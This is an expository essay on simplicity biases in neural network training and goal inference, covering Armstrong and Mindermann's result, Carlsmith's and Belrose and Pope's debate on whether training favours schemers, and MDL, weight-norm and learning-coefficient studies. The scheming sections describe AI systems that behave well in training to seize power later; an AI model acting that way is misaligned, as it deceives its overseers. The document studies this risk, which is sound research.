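A similar argument applies to reversed goals. Let −p be the planner that does with R whatever p would do with −R. Then (−p, −R) fits the behavior whenever (p, R) does, and takes only a few more bits to describe. For example, "it wants clean floors and is good at getting them" is about as long as "it wants dirty floors and is reliably bad at getting them".

The constant c depends on the language, and Armstrong and Mindermann admit that some languages make their conclusion false. A language could, for example, abbreviate the intended pair to a single 0 and make every other pair extremely long. They restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the constructions add few bits, and note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Still, their result depends much less on the choice of language than a ranking of floor and image does. Every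 ordinary programming language has a short way to write a minus sign or to pick the highest score, so the conclusion fails only in an odd language.

The claim that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones is a conjecture, which the theorem doesn't prove. The support for it comes from facts about people. A faithful account of someone's planning would have to record, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number sways what the person will pay for chocolate, and why it sways them less for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and even in one person from one occasion to the next. The conjecture seems plausible for people but less so for simple machines. For a chess program, a search procedure plus the goal "win" may be close to the shortest account of its moves, in which case length wouldn't favour the degenerate pairs, though it wouldn't rule them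 out either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also answer several objections that they had heard:

- One proposal was to charge for running time, because the greedy planner has to run π once for each available action to see which one scores highest. But a slightly longer planner can recognise a reward function of this form and run π only once, and the planner that ignores rewards is as fast as π anyway.
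- Limiting the length of only the planner, or only the reward function, doesn't help, because each degenerate pair has one part that is almost empty.
- Requiring the two parts to be similar in length excludes the three standard pairs. But a simple rule could divide all situations into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each, which spreads the length between planner and reward.

A more promising approach is to look at how the agent computes its actions. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker, and she calls even though Bob has been betting as if his were stronger. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that she will. Programs for these two versions of Alice would choose the same action here but have opposite goals. An inspector could tell them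 apart by reading their code, provided that a variable labelled "chance of winning" really stands for that. In a neural network the variables have no labels, so the inspector first has to find out what each one refers to.

The theorem doesn't affect predictions of what a trained robot will do, because all fitting pairs give the same actions, including with a photograph over the lens. It matters when someone changes one part of a pair and keeps the other. If further training improves the robot's planning, a robot with a real goal will pursue it more effectively, while one that merely runs π has no goal to pursue. The theorem also matters if a second AI system infers a goal from behaviour in order to pursue it. Without further assumptions, whatever that system does, its loss would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that fits the behaviour. People often agree about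 what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity.

### Would a scheming system have a simpler goal?

A *schemer* is a system that behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later, for some goal of its own. Hubinger has argued that simplicity might favour schemers. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so training could choose a very simple one, while a system that does what its designers intended needs their particular goal. Carlsmith examined this argument in 2023 and began by separating three things that people mean by "simple":

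- *Re-writing simplicity* is the length of the program if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. It depends on the choice of language.
- *Parameter simplicity* is roughly the number of weights that the network uses to encode the algorithm. It needs no outside language.
- *Trivial simplicity* is just another name for high prior probability. "The murderer is a man" is simpler in this sense than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog".

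Carlsmith mostly uses parameter simplicity, because there is a reason to expect training to favour it. A goal that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them available for other computation that increases reward.

Carlsmith then estimates how many parameters a schemer could save. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and represents at least 10,000 such concepts. Then each concept takes at most a million parameters on average. If a schemer's goal took a single parameter, it would save 999,999, or about a millionth of the model.

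Even this overstates the schemer's advantage, since a schemer also has to understand honesty to fake it. The schemer can save only on the parameters used to aim at a concept that the model already has. Carlsmith supposes that the model has 2^50 concepts. An efficient code needs at most 50 bits on average to pick one out, so at one parameter per bit, a schemer could save about 50 parameters, or one in twenty billion of the model's total.

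Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on how training works. It is a negligible share of the model, but if training picked solutions with probability 2^(−K), it would mean odds of about 10^15 to 1. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works this way. A change of language can also easily reverse an advantage of this size. To illustrate this, Carlsmith imagines a numbered list of concepts, with the intended goal at position 12,634, reward at 35,364, and some goals suitable for a schemer among the first 100. Specifying these positions takes about 14, 15 and 7 bits. Sorting the list differently could put the intended goal or reward first.

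Carlsmith has other doubts. A schemer has to reason about when to behave well and when to stop, and that may take more parameters than a simpler goal saves. The argument also has an odd implication: if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only to collect gold coins should end up wanting to maximise hydrogen. One could answer that concepts which matter in training become simpler to aim at, but that would apply to the intended goal and to reward too. And if training keeps pushing goals towards simplicity, a would-be schemer can't expect its goal to survive, so it has less reason to scheme. Carlsmith concludes that schemers can probably have somewhat simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the difference may be very small.

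### Counting goals

A related argument starts from the number of possible goals. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives its general form: if a process draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless there is a strong reason to expect a Y. Applied to schemers, the argument is that far more goals lead to scheming than to honest good behaviour, so training will probably produce a schemer.

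Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of rules that get all the examples right is

19,999^(100,000,000 − 992)

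Nearly all of these rules give useless answers to the other problems, yet the trained network generalised to problems it hadn't seen. So we can't infer that training is likely to find a kind of solution just because there are more of that kind. Carlsmith told them that a looser version of the argument was more persuasive. In this version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves real weight until someone explains why training would avoid it. They answer that people could have made the same argument about useless rules for addition, and that some people did make it.

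Defenders of the counting argument reply that one should count programs rather than rules. They treat each program as a string of N bits, for some large N. If the first k bits fix what the program does and the machine ignores the rest, then 2^(N−k) strings give that behaviour, or a fraction 2^(−k) of all the strings. A table of the 992 answers takes about 14,000 bits, at a little over 14 bits each. If a program for addition takes 500 bits, programs that add outnumber programs that contain the table by more than 2^13,000 to 1, so the count correctly predicts that the network will generalise.

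Steven Byrnes, in the discussion of Belrose and Pope's essay, says that counting and simplicity are two ways of making the same argument. A specification that leaves the goal to chance is shorter than one that sets helpfulness as the goal, and for the same reason it covers many more programs. A capable schemer gives the right answers in training whatever its goal, so the training data wouldn't rule those programs out. Byrnes adds that this argument assumes the ability to scheme, and that deception needs extra computation, which counts against it, though possibly only by a tiny amount.

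Another participant asked what counting contributes once each program has a weight. "Most tickets lose, so yours will" is good reasoning because every lottery ticket has the same chance, but programs with different weights don't. This objection seems right to me in substance, and it makes the dispute about the weights, as Belrose and Pope wanted.

 

If a language gives short codes to likely solutions, "simple" only means "likely", which is Carlsmith's trivial simplicity again. For any other language, someone has to show that training favours solutions that have short descriptions in that language. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming arises on its own at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Refuting an argument for scheming can't justify a figure that low, and their only other support is a few brief remarks about which functions networks learn easily.

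Belrose and Pope also doubt that goals have contents precise enough to be counted. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots, when nearly all the dots around it are flies. The floor and the camera image pose the same puzzle. Belrose and Pope think there is no hidden fact about the frog's true target, and that only its behavior in the situations it is likely to meet matters. But even without goals, a frog that snaps at a bead on a thread follows a different rule from one that doesn't, and the length of each rule depends on the language used to describe it.

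### Comparisons that survive a change of language

Some differences in description length are too large for any ordinary language to reverse. To make the table of 992 sums shorter than a program for addition, a language would need to have the answers built in or lack any reasonable way of adding. The difference is also too large for a robot without a world model, if describing floors and dirt from scratch takes 48,000 bits more than describing a tidy picture. Most of these large differences arise because one solution has to build something that the other doesn't need. A capable general system has usually built it already, so the two solutions differ only in the length of their pointers to existing concepts. That difference is a few dozen bits at most, unless the system's concepts match human ones badly. The choice of language therefore matters most for capable general systems, which are also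 the ones people worry about most.

The other comparisons that survive use the network itself as the language. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved a link between the two kinds of measure for looped Transformers that store their weights at a fixed precision. The smallest weight norm that can compute a function f, in units set by that precision, approaches

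K(f) / log₂ K(f)

in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to 1 as K(f) grows. The norm here is roughly a count of the non-zero weights. A function with a complexity of a million bits needs about 50,000 of them, and 17 more bits add less than one. An error of 1 per cent in the formula would be 500 weights, so the theorem can't rank two goals that differ by a pointer.

A direct count could show which goal is simpler for a particular trained network, given the concepts it already has. One would find the smallest change to the network's weights that makes it aim at the floor and the smallest change that makes it aim at the image, then compare the two. The answers might be opposite for two networks trained on the same data, as they are for machines A and B, but each answer would be a fact about that network instead of a choice made by whoever wrote the description.

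## Which kind of simplicity does neural network training prefer?

Even with a network's own weights as the language of description, there are several ways to measure simplicity. One can set the weights at random many times and count how often the network computes each rule. One can also look for the smallest weights that compute a given rule, or ask how precisely the weights must be set to compute it. These measures can rank the same solutions differently. None of them describes gradient descent, so using any of them to predict what training will find requires a further argument.

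### Counting random networks

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. There are 128 possible input combinations, so a string of 128 bits, one output per combination in a fixed order, describes the function the network computes. There are 2^128 such functions, about 3 × 10^38, and the network can compute almost all of them. The researchers drew random weights up to ten billion times, without any training, and recorded which function each network computed.

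If all functions were equally common, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact, some functions came up again and again. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, with no adjustable constants:

P(r) = 1 / (r ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89 r)

where r is a function's rank in order of frequency. By this formula, about one random network in 89 computes the commonest function. Over the whole list, the probabilities would span 39 orders of magnitude, though most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws can show only about the first ten.

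To see which functions were common, the researchers used Lempel-Ziv compression as a stand-in for K. In its basic form, it reads a string from left to right and splits it into phrases, ending each phrase as soon as it forms a pattern that hasn't occurred before. A string of 128 zeros takes two phrases, and a random string of that length roughly twenty. All the functions that came up often had low Lempel-Ziv complexity.

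A theorem from algorithmic information theory explains why common functions should be simple:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a K̃(f) + b)

Here K̃ is the stand-in for K, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. The idea is that a function can be specified by describing the sampling procedure and then identifying the function among its likely results. Identifying a function with probability 1/1,000 takes only about ten bits, so if the sampling procedure has a short description, the function can't be very complex.

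The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it allows simple functions that random networks hardly ever compute. Parity may be one of them. A very short program can check whether the number of ones is odd, but flipping any one bit changes the answer. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that a function's probability also correlates with how insensitive its output is to changes in the input, and by that measure parity is as complex as a function can be. This might help explain why ordinary training has such trouble learning parity.

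The size of the experiment also limits what it can say about K. Any function here takes at most about 128 bits to describe once the inputs are in order, while translating between programming languages can easily take several hundred. So the choice of language could reorder all these functions, and the results are really about Lempel-Ziv complexity and the measures that correlate with it. (Sterkenburg's objection to calling this bias "the" universal prior applies here too.)

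### A bias that is slightly too weak

The 2018 study couldn't show that networks generalise because of their bias towards simplicity, since nobody could change the bias much to test its effect. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a way to change it in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. They used ten-layer networks whose neurons apply the tanh function, and varied σ, the standard deviation of the bell curve from which they drew the starting weights. The bias is about as strong as in the earlier networks at σ = 1, and much weaker at σ = 8.

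The bias toward simple functions is still strong at σ = 8, where the simplest functions are an estimated 10^25 times more likely than the average function. But the average probability is 3 × 10^−39, so each of those simple functions comes up only about three times in 10^14 draws. Complex functions are so much more numerous that together they account for almost all the probability.

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a small change in how quickly each function's probability falls with K can greatly change which complexities are likely. If each function has probability 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly even spread like this at σ = 1. If each function instead has probability proportional to 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at each level grows as 2^(0.2K),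 and a random network is 2^16, or 65,536, times as likely to have a complexity of 100 as a complexity of 20.

They then trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set. For each of three target functions, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts. Networks that started at σ = 1 usually found a function simpler than the target, and those that started at σ = 8 usually found a more complex one. The σ = 8 networks made many more mistakes on simple targets, but both groups did badly on very complex ones. In another test, with 100 training inputs and 10,000 samples, the two groups didn't overlap: complexity was at most about 70 for networks that started at σ = 1 and at least that for those that started at σ = 8.

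Random sampling also predicted the main trends in the complexity of trained networks, for all three targets and several sizes of training set. To make the prediction, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the share of random networks at each level of complexity by the chance that such networks would fit the training data. For example, a function that is wrong on 10 per cent of inputs has a chance of 0.9^64, or about one in 850, of fitting 64 random examples. This agreement between prediction and training supports Valle Pérez and colleagues' earlier assumption that gradient descent picks almost evenly from the weights that fit the training data.

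The preprint *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) shows the same qualitative pattern with measures of complexity other than Lempel-Ziv compression, including the size of the smallest formula in a standard logical form. Networks that classify small images also did worse when they had more layers or a wider spread of starting weights. For these networks, the researchers measured complexity by the density of the boundaries between classes, and those with a wider spread of starting weights again tended towards complex functions.

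Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why networks with so many weights generalise at all from the question of what makes one reasonably good network better than another. Their results are about the first question. The choice between "make the floor clean" and "make the camera image look clean" is more like the second, because both rules work perfectly in ordinary rooms. Knowing that a bias rules out 10^19 useless functions may help very little in predicting which of two useful ones remains.

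### The smallest weights that compute a function

Weight decay, a common practice in training, shrinks a network's weights a little at every step. Musat's theorem connects small weights with short programs. It applies to looped Transformers whose weights θᵢ are whole multiples of a fixed step δ. The total weight is the sum of |θᵢ|^p for any fixed p of at least 1, so a weight of ±δ adds one unit of δ^p. If K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f, the smallest total weight a looped Transformer needs to compute f approaches K(f) / log₂ K(f) units as K(f) grows. For a program of 2^20 bits, that is about 52,000 units.

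One half of the proof turns a network into a program. A network with n non-zero weights has at most n neurons that receive any input, and removing the others doesn't change what it computes. The program stores the position of each remaining weight in about log₂ n bits, plus a few more bits for its value and for bookkeeping. A fixed routine then simulates the network. The program is about n log₂ n bits long, so K(f) can't be much larger than that.

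The other half turns a program into a network. The position of a ±δ weight can carry a lot of information, although its value carries almost none. One non-zero cell in a row of 1,024 stores ten bits, because it could be in any of 1,024 places. Musat stores the program in the positions of the non-zero cells in one large matrix. Two counters step through the rows and columns to read the program, and the rest of the network simulates a universal machine that runs it. The matrix needs about K / log₂ K non-zero cells, and the other parts of the network are small by comparison once K is large enough.

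The formula holds only for very large programs. With the matrix size used in the proof, a program of 2^20 bits needs about 387,000 non-zero cells, more than seven times the 52,000 that the formula gives. Even at 2^40 bits, about a trillion, the construction needs more than twice as many cells as the formula gives. A better choice of matrix would probably reduce the excess, but for programs of a realistic size the formula is only a rough guide.

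Musat also applies the theorem to training with weight decay. If the penalty's strength suits the task, the best possible result of training compresses the data almost as well as the best two-part code based on K. For a total of about a million bits, the penalty would have to be about 20 bits per minimal weight, which isn't how engineers set it. "Almost as well" also means only that the ratio of the two total lengths tends to 1, so the excess could still be thousands of bits.

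All of this concerns global optima, the best networks that exist. Musat's preliminary results suggest that random looped networks don't follow the universal prior, although the small Boolean networks roughly do. Suppose one draws each weight independently from the same distribution and makes the network ever wider. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of drawing a network with small weights falls to zero. If that number stays finite, almost all networks never produce any output. Musat leaves open whether the first case might still give a sensible distribution over programs.

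Giving each function a probability that falls exponentially, in base 2, with its smallest weight norm doesn't work either. There are roughly 2^K functions with complexity K, and at K = 2^20 each would have an unscaled probability of only about 2^(−52,000). Their total is huge and keeps growing with K, so no constant can scale it to 1. Minimizing the weight norm can therefore pick out short programs without making a program 2^d times as likely as one d bits longer, the odds that earlier arguments used.

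### When the layers are separate

Most networks don't loop, so they have to store a separate copy of a step each time they repeat it, as a circuit does. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, finds that in residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to the result of the one before, weight size naturally corresponds to the number of gates in a circuit.

The theory is about functions with real-number outputs, which a circuit of logic gates can only approximate. Suppose that approximating a function with an error of at most ε takes about ε^(−γ) gates. Halving the error then multiplies the circuit's size by 2^γ. If γ = 2, the circuit becomes four times as large, just as halving the error of a Monte Carlo average takes four times as many random samples. Jacot estimates that γ is about 18 for language models, so each halving would multiply the circuit's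 size by about 260,000.

Above γ = 2, the set of functions that circuits can approximate at a given rate becomes convex up to a constant factor, so a weighted average of functions in the set is also roughly in the set. A search on a convex problem usually doesn't get stuck at a poor solution, whereas finding the smallest circuit is a discrete problem, and no known method does much better than trying every circuit. A network's weights can change smoothly, so they might offer a way to use this convexity.

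Jacot's measure of weight size multiplies the absolute value of each weight by roughly how strongly that weight affects the output, then adds up the results. If the total is small, most of the connections can be removed with little effect, which leaves a small circuit. One can also build a network with a small total from a small circuit. But going from a circuit to a network and back can square the number of gates, so if the smallest circuit has a million gates, minimising the total guarantees only a circuit with at most about a trillion. The measure also favours smoothness, which is separate from circuit size.

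Program length and circuit size differ greatly for slow programs, such as the earlier one that scrambles its input a trillion times. A looped network can store that short program once and run it. In a network with separate layers, scrambling needs at least a trillion gates, so the lookup table, with about three million, is far simpler. Jacot's guarantee still wouldn't decide between them, because three million squared is nine trillion, which is more than the scrambling circuit's minimum size.

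Shaw and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about architecture by a different method. They prove that some training objectives for Transformers measure description length almost as well as K does. They store the program in a series of learned prompt tokens, and the other weights act as an interpreter that runs it. If all the layers share their weights, a program of z bits adds z bits plus a constant to the description. If the layers have separate, uncompressed weights, the upper bound on the description's length grows with the number of layers and the length of the prompt, regardless of the program's length. If the program is stored in the network's dense layers instead of the prompt, the bound grows with the square of z.

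So the statement "small weights mean short programs" is best supported for looped networks, which companies are only beginning to adopt. For ordinary networks, the better comparison is circuit size, which increases with repeated work as well as with description length. Neither theorem covers the design of most current assistants, in which a network with separate layers loops by writing text.

### How much precision the weights need

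A solution may also count as simple because its weights don't have to be exact. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, studies this for an idealised learner that uses Bayes' rule. It starts with a spread of probability over all possible weights and shifts it towards those that predict the data well. The *free energy* of a region of weights is minus the logarithm of the total probability in that region, up to a constant, so the learner favours regions with low free energy. After n examples, it is approximately

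F ≈ n L + λ log n

where L is the loss per example at the best point in the region and λ is the *learning coefficient*.

The coefficient, λ, describes how much room there is around that point. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the best. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, V(ε) shrinks as ε^λ. For a single weight w with extra loss w², w can move by √ε in either direction, so λ = 1/2. If the extra loss is w⁴, w can move by ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. With d weights, λ is d/2 if the loss rises quadratically in every direction, but neural networks have many directions in which the loss is flat or nearly flat, so their λ is smaller.

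When two solutions fit the data equally well, the terms with L cancel, and the odds are about n raised to the difference in λ. With a million examples, a difference of 1/2 gives odds of 1,000 to 1. These odds keep growing as more data arrive, even if both solutions predict every example equally well, because more data make smaller errors detectable, so the weights have to be specified more precisely. By contrast, such data would not change the odds between two programs of fixed length.

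Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, prove that λ also measures description length. To get the length of a rule's description in their code, they divide the total volume of weights by the volume that computes the rule to within ε, then take the logarithm. A rule that occupies a millionth of the volume takes about 20 bits. When ε shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the best code needs about λ log n more bits than an ideal code based on the true distribution of the data. A rule has a short description in this code because many settings of the weights compute it, and random sampling measures something close to this.

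They tested the connection on models with up to 6.9 billion weights from Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. For each checkpoint, they rounded the weights to fewer and fewer allowed values until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large range of checkpoints, the number of values at that threshold rose linearly with their estimate of λ, with an R² of 0.98. This is good evidence that the estimates track something real, but the fits leave out some checkpoints, and both quantities rise during training, so some correlation was likely anyway. The experiment also compares stages of one training run, which fit the data to different degrees, rather than two solutions that fit equally well.

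### Programs that survive their own errors

The learning coefficient reflects more than the number of weights that matter. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) shows that it can also reward error correction. The paper studies a universal machine that reads a program from a tape and may misread symbols, with a fresh chance of error on each read. Because the error probabilities can vary continuously, ordinary programs become single points in a continuous space, and singular learning theory applies to them.

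Suppose that the machine misreads a certain symbol with a small probability w. If one misreading is enough to spoil the output, the chance of a wrong output is proportional to w and the extra loss to w², so the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. If the program can recover from any C errors, it takes C + 1 to spoil the output, so the chance is at most proportional to w^(C+1) and the loss to w^(2(C+1)). For d possible errors of this kind,

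λ ≤ d / (2(C + 1))

A program that can recover from any single error thus has at most half the λ that the ordinary limit of d/2 allows.

The worked example is a machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A. Thirty different errors are possible in its code. When the machine runs for two steps on strings of one or two letters, it can recover from 24 of these errors if only one occurs at a time. If only those 24 errors can occur, λ is at most 6. Without error correction, the limit would be 12.

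A program with a smaller λ can be longer and slower than one with a larger λ. Suppose a program has 1,000 symbols, each of which matters independently, so its λ is 500. A second version adds 200 symbols that run the program three times and take a majority vote. If the vote corrects any single misreading of the original symbols, but nothing corrects misreadings of the new ones, then by the same reasoning λ is at most 1,000/4 + 200/2, or 350. The second program is 20 per cent longer and takes three times as long to run, yet a Bayesian learner with enough data would favour it.

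Murfet and Troiani state their bound only for a chosen set of allowed errors. If every kind of error is possible, a mistake in the machine's last step can spoil the output because no later step can correct it, and the bound does not constrain λ for the full space. Their argument is also about noisy programs, and it is still an open question whether trained networks show the same tendency. But the argument shows that two programs that compute the same function can have different values of λ. Neither K(f) nor the frequency with which random networks compute f distinguishes such programs.

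### What gradient descent changes

These results describe different idealised versions of training. Random sampling picks from all the weights that fit the training data, Musat's theorem is about the best possible network, and singular learning theory is about a learner that considers every setting of the weights at once. Actual training usually uses gradient descent, which starts from one setting and changes it step by step to reduce the loss.

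Random sampling has the best evidence that it resembles actual training, but that evidence comes mostly from small networks that had only just fit all their training data. Training often continues past that point. In an effect called *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, under weight decay, finds a rule that works on new ones. Training may therefore first find a solution that is common among random networks, and reach the one with the smallest weights later or not at all. The measure that fits better could depend on when training stops.

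The starting weights also affect which solution training finds. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, a wider spread of starting weights was enough to replace simple solutions with complex ones, even with the same architecture and training examples. Musat's theorem can't describe this difference, because the smallest weights that compute a function are the same wherever training begins.

No theorem yet shows that gradient descent reaches the optimum in these settings. Jacot hopes to use convexity in future work to prove that it finds approximately smallest circuits, but the present measure of weight size isn't well suited to gradient descent. In the parity experiment by Shaw and colleagues, training missed a solution that was far shorter than the one it found and scored better on the training objective. Training with this objective was also only slightly better than ordinary training,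 scoring 60 per cent on unfamiliar strings compared with 56.

The order of learning could matter for another reason. In the Pythia models, λ mostly rose during training, so the networks became harder to compress as they learned more. If a robot learns the image-based rule long before it has a usable model of the room, a measure that compares only finished solutions might still score the two rules equally.

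Most systems that people use have also been through earlier training, which changes how far their weights must move to learn something new. Urdshals and colleagues cite a language model with 335 million weights that could reach 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning on a new task by adjusting only 200 numbers, because earlier training had already built almost everything the task required. For such a model, the total size of the weights mostly reflects what it has already learned. The more relevant quantity is how much the weights would have to change from their current values to learn each new goal.

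### The floor and the camera image

None of these studies compared an outcome-defined solution with an internally defined one, and the theorems are too coarse to make that comparison for a capable system. Musat's formula can't distinguish two goals that differ only by a pointer, and Jacot's guarantee allows a circuit as large as the square of the best circuit size. The learning coefficient, λ, could in principle be precise enough, since small differences in it give large odds, but Urdshals and colleagues warn that its estimates are sensitive to the method's settings and probably differ from the true values.

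The seven-input networks are small enough to show how the measures would treat the two solutions. Let the first input be the camera's verdict, with 1 for "clean", and let the other six say whether each of six tiles is clean. In this toy, the tile readings are always right. The camera's verdict matches the actual floor in exactly 64 of the 128 possible cases, and a network trains on those. At least three rules fit all of them:

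| Rule for answering "clean" | Lempel-Ziv phrases | Two-input AND gates |
|---|---|---|
| The camera says so | 3 | 0 |
| All six tiles are clean | 3 | 5 |
| The camera says so and all six tiles are clean | 2 | 6 |

The first two rules disagree in all of the other 64 cases, yet basic Lempel-Ziv compression gives them the same score. It ranks the third rule as the simplest because that rule's output table is 127 zeros followed by a one. Counting gates instead ranks the third rule as the least simple and the camera rule as the simplest. A robot with the third rule would not be fooled by a photograph over the lens, but it would keep cleaning a spotless floor whenever the camera wrongly showed dirt.

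The ranking changes again if the state of the room is harder to infer. Suppose that "clean" meant an odd number of ones among the six readings. A short program could still compute this rule, but changing any one reading would change the answer, and random networks would probably compute it much less often than they would copy the camera's output. Drawing millions of random networks and keeping those that fit the 64 training cases would show which rule is most common, but only for that architecture and that spread of starting weights.

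## Can a simplicity measure predict which solution will be learned?

Researchers can predict what training will find by sampling random weights, but only for very small networks. For larger ones, they can list the solutions that training might find, estimate how many bits each would need to encode the training labels, and predict that the network will learn the one that needs the fewest. Marty and colleagues tested this method on networks that could use any of several features of an image.

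Their measure of cost is the two-part MDL sum, averaged over the training sets of size N that might have come up. For a rule p,

cost(p) = L(p) + N × D(p)

L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule. D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label with the rule's probabilities instead of the true ones. Noise that no rule could predict adds the same number of bits for every rule, so it doesn't affect how the rules compare.

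### Where two costs cross

As an invented example, suppose a network has to say from photographs whether floors are clean. A shortcut, "bright images show clean floors", takes 200 bits to describe and wastes 0.30 bits per example. A robust rule that looks for dirt takes 2,000 bits and wastes 0.05. Their costs are equal when

200 + 0.30N = 2,000 + 0.05N

N = 1,800 / 0.25 = 7,200

At that point both require 2,360 bits. The method predicts that the network will learn the shortcut with fewer examples and the robust rule with more.

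The crossing point is the gap in description length divided by the gap in excess bits per example. If the robust rule took only 1,100 bits, the gap in length would halve to 900 bits and the crossing point would fall to 3,600 examples. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining has this effect, because a pretrained network already holds much of the structure that a complex rule needs. Halving the gap in excess bits instead would move the crossing point to 14,400 examples, because when the shortcut is nearly as accurate, the robust rule needs more examples to make up for its greater length.

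More data doesn't always help. Suppose the photographs come from a few hundred homes, and a third rule recognises each home by its furniture, stores how often its owners clean, and combines this with how the floor looks. This rule takes 10,000 bits and wastes only 0.01 bits per example. Its total number of bits falls below the robust rule's at 8,000 / 0.04 = 200,000 examples, so the robust rule has the lowest total only between 7,200 and 200,000 examples. The third rule predicts the training labels best, but its stored information is useless or misleading in a home that wasn't in the training data.

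That window can also disappear. If the robust rule took 9,000 bits, it would need 35,200 examples to give a shorter total description than the shortcut, but the furniture rule would do so at about 33,800. The rule giving the shortest description would then change directly from the shortcut to the furniture rule, which is also unreliable, and no amount of this data would make it the robust rule.

### Digits, colours and watermarks

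Marty and colleagues adapted Coloured MNIST, a standard test in which the colour of a handwritten digit is a misleading clue to its label. They trained networks on images from a collection of 280,000 handwritten digits to say whether each digit was "high" (5 or higher). Each image belonged to one of two environments. In one, digits labelled "high" were red and the others green, and in the other the colours were reversed. Some images also had a watermark, a pattern of 32 pixels down the right-hand edge. The watermarks came from banks of random patterns, with a separate bank for each environment.

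The first scenario had no informative watermarks, and three quarters of the images came from the same environment, so colour gave the right label 75 per cent of the time and the digit's shape always did. A perfect colour rule would waste about 0.81 bits per label, and a perfect shape rule would waste none. But colour is much easier to learn than the shapes of ten digits in thousands of people's handwriting, so the method predicts that networks will use colour when they have few examples and shape when they have many.

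In the second scenario, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers also flipped 15 per cent of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicted the label only 85 per cent of the time and left about 0.61 bits of uncertainty per label. The colours followed the flipped labels, so a network that could identify the environment could predict every label from the colour. To identify the environment, it had to memorise 100 watermark patterns, 50 for each. The method predicts that networks will first use shape, the robust feature, and switch to the watermarks once they have enough data.

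The researchers trained new networks from random weights at each dataset size. To find out which features a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and measured how far accuracy fell. If accuracy fell further when they shuffled the colours than when they shuffled the digits, the network relied mainly on colour. The observed transition was the dataset size at which the larger drop switched from one feature to the other.

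Both switches occurred at about the predicted dataset sizes. The researchers then varied the task. When colour was a less reliable clue, networks stopped using it at smaller dataset sizes. When there were more watermark patterns to memorise, networks kept using the digits up to larger dataset sizes. Across these variations, the predicted and observed transition points had a correlation of 0.976. The points also lay close to the line on which the two are equal, so the predictions were not consistently off by, say, a factor of two, which a high correlation alone would not rule out.

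The main mismatch was that the best-scoring rule switches abruptly at the crossing point, while real networks gradually shifted which kind of feature they relied on. Marty and colleagues think this is because each of their candidate rules uses only one kind of feature. Near a crossing point, a rule that uses some of both may score better than either.

### Measuring length by watching a network learn

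The excess bits per example are easy to estimate by testing a rule on new images. The description length L(p) is harder, and Marty and colleagues used prequential coding for it. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the images and the same training algorithm, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the first few labels, which cost about one bit each, and both parties train a network on them. They use that network's predictions to encode the next labels more cheaply, train again, and so on. At the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the final network without ever having received its weights. The bits spent beyond what the final network would have needed for the same labels are an estimate of that network's description length:

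L(p_N) ≈ Σ (loss on label i before training on it − final network's loss on label i)

For example, suppose the final network's loss is 0.05 bits per label. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode, the next 900 take 0.40 bits each, and the next 9,000 take 0.10 bits each. Subtracting 0.05 bits for every label leaves an excess of 95 + 315 + 450, or 860 bits. Retraining after every label would take far too long, so the researchers retrained only at a few dataset sizes, spaced further and further apart, as in this example.

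To measure one feature at a time, they made training sets in which they randomly shuffled the other features. In the set for digit shape, neither colour nor watermark was related to the label. They also counted partly trained networks as candidates, because a network that uses only a few strokes of each digit has a shorter description than a fully trained one but makes more mistakes. Each feature therefore gave a family of lines, and the prediction at each N was the lowest line across all features.

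*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) recommends much the same calculation as a convenient but crude estimate, since it only requires adding up the area between an old training run's loss curve and the curve's final level. Yang and colleagues give the calculation a firmer basis by proving that the expected excess is at least the description length of the trained weights, measured in a code that gives the shortest descriptions to the weights the training algorithm produces most often.

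"Simple" here means roughly "easy for this kind of network to learn", so the experiment shows that you can predict which features a network will use when all are available from how quickly it learns each one alone and how well each one predicts the labels. This could have failed, for example if learning one feature had interfered with learning another. But it isn't evidence that networks prefer short programs, because the experiment didn't measure program length.

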